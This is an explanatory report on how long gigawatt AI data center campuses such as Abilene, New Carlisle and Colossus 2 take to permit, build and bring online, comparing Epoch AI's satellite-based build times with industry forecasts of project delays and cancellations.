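# How long it takes to permit, staff and build a gigawatt AI campus

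## What a gigawatt AI campus is and how one gets built

A gigawatt campus is a group of neighboring data center buildings with a total power capacity of about 1,000 megawatts (MW) or more. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. A data center holds computers and the equipment that powers and cools them, and campuses of this size exist mainly to train and run AI models. Very few exist so far. Epoch AI, a research organization, tracks them through satellite images, permits and company statements. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists the three largest in November 2026 as Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which the AI company Anthropic uses; Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's xAI; and the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI.

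The date a campus opens limits the size of training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models. The computing power used for the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. A company whose next site opens late therefore has to train a smaller model, split the work between distant sites or let the run take longer. Bye warned in *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* that without larger sites, some runs would take several years.

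### The parts of a campus

Abilene is a convenient example because the companies that built it have described it at length. It has eight single-story buildings, each with four data halls (the rooms that hold the computers) around a central utility hall. According to *Project Team Pushes Limits on Abilene Data Center Job*, an article in the construction magazine ENR, one data hall covers 106,000 square feet and has room for 500 racks, the tall cabinets that hold servers, with a combined computing load of up to 25 MW. Racks in AI data centers are so heavy that they stand on concrete slabs instead of the raised floors common in older data centers (Fortune, 2026).

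Much of the equipment is outdoors. Rows of chillers, which are large refrigeration units with fans on top, release the computers' heat into the air. Lines of diesel generators beside the buildings provide backup power; the plans for one site Amazon is building for Anthropic include 238. A substation lowers the voltage of the electricity from the transmission lines. Abilene's larger substation covers 12.5 acres and has five main transformers, according to *Abilene Data Center Development*, a project page from Mortenson, the contractor that built the substation. The campus also has its own 340 MW gas-turbine plant, which the builders added because the area's existing 200 MW substation could not supply all eight buildings.

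A gigawatt campus takes up far more land than its computing buildings do. Epoch AI measured the Abilene site at about 3.5 square kilometers (875 acres) and found that its eight computing buildings cover a tenth of it. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, the largest site in the same comparison, covers about 11 square kilometers.

Campus layouts vary. New Carlisle reached 1,037 MW of computing capacity with 18 smaller buildings, and Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* describes it as cooled directly with air, without the usual external cooling plant. The first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, has three very large buildings on 315 acres. Microsoft's *Inside the world’s most powerful AI datacenter* (2025) lists 46.6 miles of foundation piles, 120 miles of underground power cable and 172 cooling fans, each 20 feet across, among the quantities involved.

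The cost model in Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts a campus with a gigawatt of computing capacity at roughly $38 billion. About $26 billion of that is for servers and network equipment, and the other $12 billion is for buildings, land and utility works. The servers and network equipment, about two thirds of the total, arrive near the end of the job and generate no revenue until the power and cooling work.

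### IT power and facility power

Companies quote the size of a campus in two different ways, and the gap between them is large enough to cause real confusion. IT power is the capacity available to the computing equipment alone. Facility power adds cooling, lighting and the electricity that the site loses in converting current from one form to another. To get from one to the other, Epoch AI multiplies:

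facility power = IT power × peak PUE

PUE stands for power usage effectiveness, and the peak value is the ratio between the two capacities. Epoch AI's default is 1.2 for hyperscalers, the few companies such as Google and Amazon that build the largest data centers for their own use, and 1.4 for everyone else. A campus with 1,000 MW of IT power therefore needs 1,200 to 1,400 MW in all. Going the other way, a campus with 1,000 MW of facility power can run between 714 and 833 MW of computers. (Companies often publish a lower PUE than this. Google averaged 1.09 in 2025, but that is a yearly average of energy use, and cooling needs more power on hot days.)

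Each building at Abilene has about 103 MW of IT power and 147 MW of facility power, a ratio of 1.43. The eight buildings together have 824 MW of IT power and 1,176 MW of facility power, so Abilene is a gigawatt campus only if cooling is included. Abilene is part of Stargate, the program of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. For another Stargate site, in Shackelford County, Texas, the developer Vantage gives 1.4 gigawatts of IT power, which Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) converts to about 2 gigawatts of facility power, given the hot summers and the type of cooling.

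Many of these figures are also estimates. Epoch AI often estimates IT power from the number and size of the cooling units it can see, and it expects about 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For New Carlisle's 1,037 MW, that means a range of about 740 to 1,450 MW.

### The order of work

Developers choose a campus site mainly for whether it can supply hundreds of megawatts within a few years. Distance from cities matters much less, because an AI model takes far longer to generate an answer than the network takes to carry it.

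The developer then needs control of the land, through a purchase, a lease or an option to buy. Several companies may be involved. At Abilene, according to Baxtel's trade directory entry *Lancium*, Lancium owns the land and the electrical infrastructure, and the developer Crusoe leases the land and constructs the buildings. Oracle owns the chips inside, and OpenAI uses them.

The developer next signs an agreement with the electric utility, and usually has to pay well before receiving any power. ENR reported that Hut 8, the developer of a planned one-gigawatt campus in Texas, signed a connection agreement with the utility AEP Texas, paid its contribution toward the grid works and started work on a substation. A developer also applies for permits, which can include rezoning, building permits and an air permit for generators and turbines.

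The log that Microsoft kept for its neighbors in Wisconsin is probably the best public record of the physical work. According to Microsoft's *Mount Pleasant datacenter project update*, crews fenced the site and made entrances in June 2023, and planned to drive test piles in July to learn how much weight the soil could hold. By late July the company had permits to go ahead, and clearing and grading followed. Crews started driving foundation piles in November. By late February 2024 the first steel frames were going up while other crews were still driving piles, and the utility was about to start building a substation on the same land.

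Once a building has its structure and roof, it is called a shell. Fit-out, the installation of electrical, cooling, network and computing equipment in the shell, can take as long as all the work before it. For the first Abilene building, the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2024) lists a planned nine-month fit-out, from December 2024 to September 2025, at a cost of $140 million.

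The next stage is commissioning, when engineers test the power and cooling systems under load before the expensive chips are installed. They use load banks, machines that draw electricity and give off heat as the computers would. The tests depend on one another. *Delay Claims in Data Centre Construction*, a guide by the construction law firm Fenwick Elliott, warns that a shortage affecting a single contractor can delay the whole sequence, as can a lack of load banks or test power. After the tests, technicians install the racks, connect them and start the first workload.

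### What can overlap

On a large site, nearly all stages of the work overlap. In March 2026, crews at Mount Pleasant were finishing interiors in the first phase, putting up steel in the second and moving earth for the third. Permitting and construction also overlapped there, since Microsoft's 2023 schedule still depended on later approvals when grading began.

Design and construction can overlap as well. The Abilene team broke ground ten weeks after its first design meeting, according to Building Design+Construction's *What hyperscale data centers teach the construction industry*, an article by one of the builders. Each data hall took about ten months from start to power, so building the eight halls in the first two buildings one after another would have taken about 80 months. The team delivered all eight in under 18 months, with crews moving straight to another hall when they finished their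 part of one.

The order of work within a single hall is much less flexible. Crews have to lay the foundation before they put up the steel, and the roof has to be on before they install the switchgear. They can't test a cooling system under load until it has both power and coolant. Racks are a partial exception. Oracle began delivering them to Abilene in June 2025, three months before fit-out of the first building was due to finish, presumably to the halls that were ready first.

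Power supply is the biggest job that can proceed in parallel with constructing the buildings. Mortenson started Abilene's first substation in May 2022, two years before land clearing began for the data centers.

### The critical path

Because so many steps overlap, adding up their durations overstates how long a campus takes. The finish date depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each has to wait for the one before. Steps outside that chain have some slack, which planners call float. GAO's *Ten Best Practices*, a scheduling guide from the US Congress's audit agency, defines total float as the time a step can slip before the project's finish date moves.

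The schedule below covers the first building on an imaginary campus. Its durations are illustrative round numbers, not measurements.

| Step | Months | Waits for steps | Starts at month | Ends at month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose site and secure land | 4 | – | 0 | 4 |
| 2. Power agreement | 6 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| 3. Permits | 6 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| 4. Build substation | 12 | 2, 3 | 10 | 22 |
| 5. Clear and grade land | 2 | 3 | 10 | 12 |
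| 6. Foundations | 3 | 5 | 12 | 15 |
| 7. Shell | 4 | 6 | 15 | 19 |
| 8. Fit-out | 6 | 7 | 19 | 25 |
| 9. Commissioning | 3 | 4, 8 | 25 | 28 |
| 10. Install racks and start first workload | 2 | 9 | 28 | 30 |

The steps add up to 48 months of work, but the first workload starts at month 30 because some steps run in parallel. The critical path runs through the land, the permits and the building, and takes 30 months (4 + 6 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 3 + 2). The chain through the power agreement and the substation takes 27 months.

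If the developer pays extra to build the substation in 9 months instead of 12, it is ready at month 19 but has no building to supply for another six months. The first workload still starts at month 30. But cutting two months from fit-out would move that start to month 28.

Shortening fit-out brings the finish forward only up to a point. Cutting it by four months moves the finish by three, to month 27, because commissioning then has to wait for the substation, which is now on the critical path. The eCampusOntario textbook *Fundamental Scheduling Procedures* points out that a project can also have two critical paths at once, in which case a delay on either delays the whole project. In the example, this happens when fit-out takes exactly three months.

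The substation in the example has three months of float, so it can finish as late as month 25 without delaying the first workload. If it takes 18 months to build instead of 12, the first workload slips to month 33. Such a delay is realistic because transformers, generators and switchgear can take 12 to 24 months or longer to arrive, according to McKinsey's *The capex crucible*. If the developer waits until month 10 to order a transformer that takes 24 months to arrive, the substation can't be ready before month 34, and the first workload can't run before month 39. Developers who can afford to order much earlier do so.

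McKinsey also describes a data center operator that rearranged the shell and fit-out work on a 20 MW project so that delays in those tasks no longer delayed completion. The build went about 10% faster. This is a consultancy's account of one facility a fiftieth the size of a gigawatt campus, and the work may be harder to rearrange on a site with thousands of workers.

### When the clock starts and stops

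The imaginary campus took 30 months from the start of the site search to its first workload, 26 months from the day the developer secured the land, and 20 months from land clearing. If the build is counted as finished when the shell is complete, it took 9 months from land clearing. Reaching a gigawatt takes longer. If each building has 147 MW of facility power, as at Abilene, the campus needs seven of them, and if they open two months apart, the seventh starts work at month 42.

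Real announcements differ just as widely in the start date they use. Microsoft (2026) counted 25 months for its first Mount Pleasant facility, from the announcement in May 2024 to completion in June 2026. Its construction log shows that site preparation began in the summer of 2023, and counting from July of that year, the project took 35 months. At Abilene, the city annexed the land in 2021, three years before the clearing that most accounts treat as the start of the project.

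The end point is harder to date. Crusoe (2025) said its first two buildings received power within a year of the start of construction in June 2024, and it declared the first phase live at the end of September 2025. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* shows only one of the two buildings fully operational by then, with the other following in late December. Both accounts can be right, because a building can have electricity for months before all its computers are running.

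Epoch AI compares sites using three dates: the first visible clearing or construction, the first sign of operation, and when facility power passes one gigawatt. These dates make sense for work based on satellite images, but they leave out the years of negotiation before site work begins. The second date is partly an assumption, because Epoch AI assumes by default that operation starts 150 days after the roof is finished, or later if the cooling or power equipment is not yet in place.

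Developers' forecasts often use another end point, delivery, which is the day the developer hands the completed building to the tenant. Vantage expects to deliver its first building in Shackelford County in late 2026, but the data center will not be fully operational until later.

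## Build times measured from satellite images and filings

The most consistent build times come from Epoch AI's database. In late November 2026, it covered 99 AI data centers with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power.

### How Epoch AI dates a build

The early dates come from satellite images. Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellites arrive about every three days, weather permitting, and are sharp enough to show cleared earth and finished roofs. Epoch AI needs much sharper images to count cooling fans, with pixels of about 30 centimeters or less, and these arrive sporadically. It has five such images of New Carlisle and two of Hyperion, so months can pass between sharp images of a site.

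Cooling equipment is the usual guide to capacity. Almost all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so a site can't run more computers than it can cool:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Epoch AI estimated the capacity of each cooling unit with a model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model uses features visible from above, such as the number and diameter of the fans. At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-meter fans, and the model gave 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit document for the same site lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

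The true cooling capacity could be twice the figure from Epoch AI's cooling model or half of it, depending on how hard the operator runs the fans, according to product specifications. Where Epoch AI had another estimate for comparison, the model's figure was between 77% and 118% of it, but Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on the same reference data. Mistaking one type of cooler for another causes bigger errors. An early estimate for Microsoft's campus in Mount Pleasant was 1.5 GW, unrealistic for a building of that size, because Epoch AI had mistaken dry condensers for evaporative towers.

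When a company discloses its chips, Epoch AI can estimate a campus's power without relying on the cooling fans visible in satellite images. It multiplies the power of the AI servers by 1.14 to allow for other computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) takes server power from a stock-market filing by SpaceX, which now owns xAI, and uses satellite images mainly for dates. The filing gives 210 MW of server power for the first cluster of chips, which works out to 239 MW of IT power. A second cluster, with 220 MW of server power, brings total IT power to 490 MW, and a further 400 MW of server power brings it to 946 MW.

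Air permits list backup generators, and Texas building filings include planned completion dates, although builders often change their plans after filing.

The date when computers start running is the hardest to establish, because little changes on the outside of the building. By default, Epoch AI assumes they start 150 days after the roof is finished, to allow for fit-out, racks and network connections. It uses better evidence when available, such as a company statement or a drone video.

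### Months from land clearing to computing power

The table below combines the Epoch AI pages for New Carlisle, Abilene and Colossus 2 with three others from 2026: *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, on the campus in Fayetteville, Georgia; *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*, on the campus in Mount Pleasant; and *Meta Prometheus*, on Meta's scattered campus in New Albany, Ohio. A company statement, a filing or direct evidence of running machines supports each "observed" entry. Epoch AI inferred each "estimated" entry from the look of the buildings, the pace of earlier ones or a default rule.

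| Site and start of land clearing | Date | Months since clearing | IT power running (MW) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Feb 2024 | Jun 2025 | 16 | 398 | Observed |
| | Dec 2025 | 22 | 626 | Estimated |
| | Mar 2026 | 25 | 910 | Estimated |
| | Oct 2026 | 32 | 1,037 | Estimated |
| Abilene, May 2024 | Sep 2025 | 16 | 103 | Observed |
| | Dec 2025 | 19 | 206 | Observed |
| | May 2026 | 24 | 412 | Estimated |
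| | Sep 2026 | 27 | 618 | Observed |
| | Nov 2026 | 29 | 824 | Estimated |
| Colossus 2, Feb 2025 | Oct 2025 | 8 | 239 | Observed |
| | Apr 2026 | 13 | 490 | Observed |
| | Jun 2026 | 15½ | 946 | Estimated |
| | Nov 2026 | 21 | 1,246 | Estimated |
| Fayetteville, Apr 2023 | Oct 2025 | 30 | 321 | Observed |
| | Jun 2026 | 38 | 636 | Estimated |
| Mount Pleasant, Jul 2023 | Apr 2026 | 33 | 369 | Observed |
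| Prometheus, Apr 2022 | Oct 2025 | 42 | 76 | Estimated |
| | Jan 2026 | 45 | 368 | Estimated |
| | Aug 2026 | 53 | 471 | Observed |
| | Nov 2026 | 56 | 676 | Estimated |

Outside evidence supports several of the observed entries. In October 2025 the head of Amazon's cloud business said about 500,000 chips were running in Indiana, a figure Epoch AI found consistent with New Carlisle's first seven buildings. Microsoft told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that Fayetteville had started operating that month (*Microsoft's newest AI superfactory opens at sprawling Fayetteville campus*, 2025). In September 2026 an Oracle executive told investors that the company had delivered six of Abilene's eight buildings, with 618 MW, to its customer.

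The newest figures are less certain than they look because they include projected dates. The latest high-resolution image of New Carlisle dates from June 2026, when the last two of its 18 buildings still had unfinished equipment around them. Epoch AI counted these two as running from October 19. It got that date by adding five months to when their roofs probably went on, then four more for commissioning and the missing equipment. At Abilene, Epoch AI expected the last two buildings to need seven more months from March, because an earlier building had taken that long from a similar stage. Oracle gave no date for them.

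The starting points also differ. At Colossus 2, xAI cleared land next to an existing building, so its eight months exclude some of the work the other sites had to do. Meta started clearing land at Prometheus in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release, and the campus now includes rented buildings and tents. Its 42 months are probably a poor guide to how fast Meta can build a campus designed for AI from the start.

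### The first opening and the growth after it

Dividing a site's capacity by its age combines how long the first buildings take with how quickly the rest follow. The next table separates the two, using the latest entry for each site, including estimates.

| Site | Months to first capacity | First capacity (MW) | MW added per month afterwards | MW per month since land clearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
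| New Carlisle | 16 | 398 | 40 | 32 |
| Abilene | 16 | 103 | 55 | 28 |
| Colossus 2 | 8 | 239 | 77 | 60 |
| Fayetteville | 30 | 321 | 39 | 17 |
| Mount Pleasant | 33 | 369 | none yet | 11 |
| Prometheus | 42 | 76 | 44 | 12 |

The time to first capacity varies fivefold between sites, but the rate of growth after that varies only twofold. Four of the five sites with measurable growth added between 39 and 55 MW a month. New Carlisle and Fayetteville grew at almost the same rate after opening, but Fayetteville took 14 months longer to open.

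Colossus 2 looks faster in both its early start and its growth, but the evidence for its growth is weaker. The observed entries show that it added 251 MW in five and a half months, or about 45 MW a month. That is about the same rate as Abilene's observed growth between September 2025 and September 2026. The higher figure for Colossus 2 depends on estimates from June and November, one of which combines the expansion described in SpaceX's filing with Epoch AI's count of coolers and turbines.

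A steady 45 MW a month mostly reflects the time between one building's completion and the next. Crews can't necessarily put up a 45 MW building in a month, because the later buildings were already under construction when the first one opened. At Abilene, the later buildings took longer, if anything. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More Than Its Competitors'*, an analysis by a firm that tracks data center projects, puts the first pair at 12 months from the start of vertical construction. Crusoe began the second pair in March 2025, planned to finish in a year, and still didn't have them online in June 2026.

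The size of the first opening matters a great deal. With Abilene's ratio of facility power to IT power, it takes about 700 MW of IT power to make a gigawatt of facility power. Starting from 103 MW and adding 55 MW a month, the campus needs another 11 months to get there. If it had opened with 398 MW, as New Carlisle did, five or six months would have been enough. (New Carlisle's first figure may owe something to the method, however. Epoch AI dated all seven buildings together, since their roofs had been on for more than five months, and some of them could have been running earlier.)

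### Buildings that look finished

In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected its figures for Abilene. A report it published on April 17 had counted four of the eight buildings as operational and given the site 600 MW of facility power. Five days later Oracle posted that 200 MW was running there, the IT power of two buildings. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) lowers the April figure to about 300 MW of facility power, moves the 600 MW date from the start of April to late May, and moves the last two buildings from July to November.

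Satellite images from March showed everything in place at buildings 3 and 4. The only visible sign that they might not be operating was that their parking lots had fewer cars than those beside the first two buildings. Even the revised date in late May may have been too early, because Cleanview still listed the buildings as offline in June.

The 150-day default for the time from finished roof to opening looks too short at these sites. Building 4 at Abilene had a finished roof by late September 2025, about eight months before its revised opening date. At New Carlisle, building 11 took more than seven months from the image of its completed roof to its estimated opening, and building 16 took nearly six. Some of these opening dates are estimates, but they are based on later and closer inspection rather than a fixed allowance.

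A missing power supply can stretch the gap much further. At Prometheus, one of the northern tents had its roof by October 2025, but on August 31, 2026, a group of those tents that looked complete was still waiting for gas power plants. For the southern group, an infrared drone video gave unusually direct evidence, showing hot roof vents on four of the six tents (67%). That is close to the 69% of the neighboring plant's turbine capacity that was running.

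Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana had roofs on its first two buildings by April 2026. Under the default assumption, they would have been running by mid-September, but Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* (2026) gives January 2028 for the whole first phase, based on a statement by Meta. Power stations for a 1.8 GW load were due to enter service on December 1, 2026, so grid connection doesn't explain all of the remaining wait.

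Company statements can be wrong in the same direction. In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached a gigawatt, but the satellite image Epoch AI examined showed cooling for only about 350 MW, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, which builds on Epoch AI's project, argues against relying on permits and company publications alone, and cases like this support that argument. At Abilene, though, a company statement corrected the satellite estimate.

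### Five forecasts and their outcomes

When Epoch AI launched the database on November 4, 2025, its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast when five campuses would pass one gigawatt of facility power. The site pages give IT power, so testing the forecasts requires a ratio of facility power to IT power. The table uses Epoch AI's default of 1.2 for New Carlisle and the site's own ratio of 1.43 for Abilene. It gives results for both 1.2 and 1.4 for the other three campuses, because it isn't obvious which default fits a site that xAI runs, one that the developer QTS built for Microsoft, or one that Meta partly rents.

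| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Facility power (MW) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 1,092 in March 2026 | About 2 months late |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 1,135 to 1,324 in June 2026 | About 4 months late |
| Fayetteville | March 2026 | 763 to 890 in November 2026 | Not reached |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | 811 to 946 in November 2026 | Not reached |
| Abilene | July 2026 | 1,176 in November 2026 | About 4 months late |

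All five forecasts were too early, even though they were short-range and Epoch AI could already see most of the buildings. New Carlisle was expected to need two or three more months but took more than four, and Colossus 2 was expected to need about three but took seven.

Slow construction explains only part of this. Epoch AI had called Fayetteville a borderline case, and it now expects the campus to stay at 636 MW of IT power unless the two new shells also turn out to be Microsoft's. In April 2026, it removed five ordinary data centers and a tent from its count for Prometheus, after an industry expert explained that they weren't part of the AI cluster. By Epoch AI's current dates, the rest of Prometheus will pass a gigawatt of facility power between January and July 2027, 8 to 14 months behind the forecast.

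Only three campuses in the database have reached a gigawatt of facility power. Counting from land clearing, Colossus 2 took about 15½ months, New Carlisle about 25 months and Abilene about 29 months. The Abilene figure depends on two buildings that had no confirmed opening date.

The error in the power estimates also makes the dates uncertain. New Carlisle needs 833 MW of IT power to reach a gigawatt of facility power. If its true capacity is 1.4 times the estimate, the upper end of Epoch AI's 80% range, it reached a gigawatt in December 2025, before the forecast date. If its true capacity is the estimate divided by 1.4, the site had only about 890 MW of facility power in October 2026 and still hasn't reached a gigawatt. Cleanview's own satellite analysis also puts the crossing in March 2026, which supports the estimate, although anyone studying images of the same roofs would probably get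 a similar date. The capacity estimate for Abilene is more certain, since Crusoe and Oracle have both given figures that work out to 103 MW of IT power per building.

Epoch AI's later forecasts have slipped too. A June 2026 edition of its data listed New Carlisle's last two buildings as opening on June 21, four months earlier than the date Epoch AI now gives. The same edition said Prometheus took the record for computing capacity in late May, with the equivalent of 760,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The current page for Prometheus gives 419,000 for that month, so Epoch AI has withdrawn a record it had classed as observed.

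Mount Pleasant came closer to its forecast. Epoch AI had forecast a first phase in March 2026, and Microsoft said the site was operational in mid-April. The forecast for the whole campus has moved from September 2027 to May 2028, but Microsoft redesigned the later phases in the meantime, replacing their original layout with nine buildings. Satellite images had shown work on the second phase stopping in January 2025. The forecast for Hyperion's first phase hasn't changed.

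### The later Stargate sites

Six more US sites belong to Stargate, and none had computers running at the last update. Every opening date for them is an estimate.

The most detailed schedule is for Shackelford County, Texas, where Vantage began clearing land in August 2025. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026) takes each building's construction completion date from state filings and adds six months for commissioning and installation. On this schedule, the first 140 MW of IT power would be running in August 2027, 24 months after clearing began. The campus would reach a gigawatt of facility power in March 2028, after 31 months, and all ten buildings would be running in November 2028, after 39 months. In the June data, the first building was due in January 2027, seven months earlier than in the current schedule.

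That schedule implies adding about 85 MW a month after the first opening, nearly twice the observed rate at Abilene and more than the estimated rate at Colossus 2. Vantage may manage this because it can work on ten similar buildings in parallel, but no site in the first table has sustained that pace for a year.

There is much less evidence about the campus in Milam County, also in Texas. SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy started clearing land in September 2025 and had steel and roofing on the first building by March. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* (2026) bases its estimate on earlier campuses, which took a median of 2 to 2.5 years from land clearing to a gigawatt. At that pace, Milam would reach a gigawatt around January 2028. But Epoch AI considers delays more likely than speedups and the track record too short to trust, so it moved the estimate to the end of 2028.

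Clearing for the campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, began in October 2025. A stormwater permit lists the end of 2027 as the completion date for the related construction. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026) adds a year to that date and estimates that the campus will have 1,750 MW of IT power at the end of 2028. According to Cleanview, seven months into the job crews hadn't started building above the foundations. In late June the site still had no finished roofs.

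The Saline Township site in Michigan, with 1.4 GW of planned facility power, started in late 2025, and the 1.3 GW Port Washington site in Wisconsin started in early 2026. Both were at the foundation stage in April 2026. Epoch AI projected that these two sites, along with Shackelford, Milam and New Mexico, would be completed in the last quarter of 2028. Five sites with different developers, sizes and power supplies are unlikely to finish within three months of each other, so the shared date is best read as "about three years after the start". The remaining site, in Lordstown, Ohio, will probably have no more than 0.3 GW and has no projected completion date.

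### Projects the images miss

The database is biased toward projects that go well. Epoch AI adds a planned site only after construction has started, and only if it thinks the site has a significant chance of being completed. A developer that spent three years on a rezoning and then built quickly would look fast, and one that lost the rezoning vote wouldn't appear at all.

A related problem is that averages over finished campuses leave out slow projects until they finish. Meta started clearing land at Hyperion two months before xAI did at Colossus 2. After almost two years, Hyperion still has no computing power, so averages of time to first operation don't yet include it. If it opens in January 2028, it will enter them at about 36 months.

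Epoch AI's database is also incomplete. In early December 2026, Epoch estimated that it covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch gives priority to the largest sites, so coverage should be better for gigawatt campuses than for ordinary ones, at least in the United States.

SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) covers a wider set of projects, following 138 in the US that were scheduled to come online in 2025 and made up about 82% of the capacity added that year. The review is partly an advertisement for SynMax's satellite monitoring, which it sells to companies that plan around construction dates. The median build was five months shorter than in SynMax's earlier data, and large projects finished about as fast as small ones or faster.

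The improvement is hard to apply to a gigawatt campus. The 138 projects total 9 GW and average 65 MW each, less than a single building at Abilene. SynMax also excluded extreme delays and the very fastest projects, such as Meta's tents, from its medians. The review gives the improvement but not the build times themselves, so readers can't compare its median with the 16 months at New Carlisle and Abilene.

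SynMax's count of announcements is more useful here because it includes projects that never reached construction. Developers had announced nearly 600 projects for 2026, totaling more than 30 GW. As of April, SynMax considered about 200 of them, totaling around 10 GW, likely to come online that year. It didn't separate delayed projects from those that developers had dropped.

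## Industry forecasts of how much planned capacity will be late

Satellite tracking mostly covers sites where construction has started. Several firms instead start from the list of all announced projects, and their forecasts look far worse than a delay of a few months. SynMax, for example, judged that only about a third of the capacity announced for 2026 was likely to open that year.

### Three forecasts for 2026

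The most widely repeated figure comes from Sightline Climate, which sells data on energy projects. Sightline Climate (2026) predicted that 30–50% of the data center capacity due to open in 2026 would not open that year. In February 2026, the firm's database held 777 data centers larger than 50 MW, announced around the world since 2024 and totaling 190 GW. Roughly 140 of them, with at least 16 GW, were due to open in 2026. Only about 5 GW of this was under construction, while the other 11 GW had been announced but not started.

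Its evidence from 2025 pointed the same way. Of 110 projects due that year, 26% were late, and developers quietly changed the target dates of another 10%, according to Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026). (Sightline's own announcement applies the 26% to capacity instead of projects, which would be a different result if the late projects were unusually large or small.)

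In May, Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) forecast that about 60% of the US capacity scheduled for the next year would open on time, and about 50% of the capacity scheduled for the next two years. Historically, about 72% of data centers due within four quarters had opened on time. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, because the historical figure is a share of data centers rather than of capacity. The schedules came from Aterio, a data provider that uses permits, official announcements and satellite images.

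The 13.6 GW that Goldman describes as "scheduled" for 2026 probably already includes an allowance for delays, because it is almost exactly the 2.2 GW that opened in the first quarter plus the 11.5 GW that Goldman's analysts expected in the other three after allowing for delays. If it does, developers had scheduled about 19 GW for those three quarters (11.5 / 0.6) and about 21 GW for the whole year.

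| Forecast | Scheduled for 2026 (GW) | Expected to open in 2026 (GW) | Share expected on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline, February, worldwide | 16 | 8 to 11 | 50–70% |
| SynMax, April | Over 30 | About 10 | About a third |
| Goldman Sachs, May, US only | About 21 (inferred) | About 14 | 60% after the first quarter |

SynMax and Sightline expected about the same amount of new capacity, but SynMax forecast that a much larger share of planned capacity would be late, mainly because it counted more announcements. A percentage from either forecast is therefore hard to interpret without the total it is based on.

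Sightline's prediction is also hard to reconcile with its own construction count, so either the prediction was too optimistic or the count was too low. Sightline predicted that 8 to 11 GW would open in 2026, but only 5 GW was under construction in February. The other 3 to 6 GW would have to come from projects with no visible work, with ten months left in the year and a typical build taking 12 to 18 months by Sightline's estimate. Sightline acknowledged that this capacity would need a dramatic acceleration, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays*.

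The second explanation is more likely. Sightline counted nearly 6 GW of openings worldwide in 2025, while Goldman counted 8.5 GW in the United States alone. Some of that gap exists because Sightline left out smaller data centers and anything announced before 2024. The research firm SemiAnalysis checked the construction figure against satellite images, and *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reported that the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than 5 GW.

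All of these firms have commercial interests. Sightline's clients include electric utilities, which have to decide how much generation to build for customers that may never arrive. Goldman's forecast comes from its commodities team, which needs a national total to predict electricity demand and has less need to know when each campus will open. SemiAnalysis sells a rival forecast to investors and technology companies, and its article is partly an attack on competitors.

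### Why announcements overstate real plans

According to Goldman, a developer that wants one data center often applies in several regions at once and builds only at the most favorable site. Each application looks like a separate customer to a utility. The energy news outlet Latitude Media similarly reports that developers announce projects in parallel to find out which can get local approval and a power contract first.

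By April 2026, the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, was assessing requests for more than 410 GW from large electricity users, nearly five times the grid's record peak demand. Data centers accounted for over 87% of that. Knuhtsen and colleagues classed 311 GW of the data center requests as phantom demand, leaving about 50 GW that they took seriously. Speculative requests slowed after Texas began to require proof of control over the site, a study fee of at least $100,000 and an agreement to cut consumption when the grid is short of power.

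Other projects have a single site but little else. Energy Abundance announced a 5 GW campus called Data City, with 300 MW to open in 2026, but satellite images showed no physical progress. In June 2025, APR Energy announced a 400 MW campus in Texas with a first phase due in early 2026, while it was still looking for developers and customers. An announcement costs almost nothing and may attract a tenant or an investor who can pay for the land, a connection study and a deposit on transformers.

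Forecasters can overstate delays by misreading a developer's schedule. Cloudburst planned a 1.2 GW campus in San Marcos, Texas, but only 50 MW of it was due in 2026. Some public estimates listed the full 1.2 GW for that year, 24 times the capacity that could actually be late, so they would show a delay even if the developer met its schedule.

SemiAnalysis treats a project as past the riskiest stage once the developer has at least two, and preferably all three, of secured land, a defined power source and approved permits. Orders for equipment with long delivery times are further evidence, since suppliers want deposits. The firm forecasts a date of 2028 or later for most projects that fail this test, whatever date the developer has given. It notes that a data center can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery, so a newcomer's promise to open within a year deserves suspicion.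 Developers of a quarter of the 140 projects on Sightline's list for 2026 hadn't disclosed how they would get electricity.

### Delays and cancellations

Goldman's 60% forecast implies that 40% of capacity will not open on time, but Goldman doesn't say how much of that will open later and how much will never open. News coverage has often failed to separate the two. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) said that about a third of the data centers due in 2026 would be delayed or might never be built. After Bloomberg used Sightline's figures in April, other outlets misreported them as showing that half of the year's data centers had been canceled.

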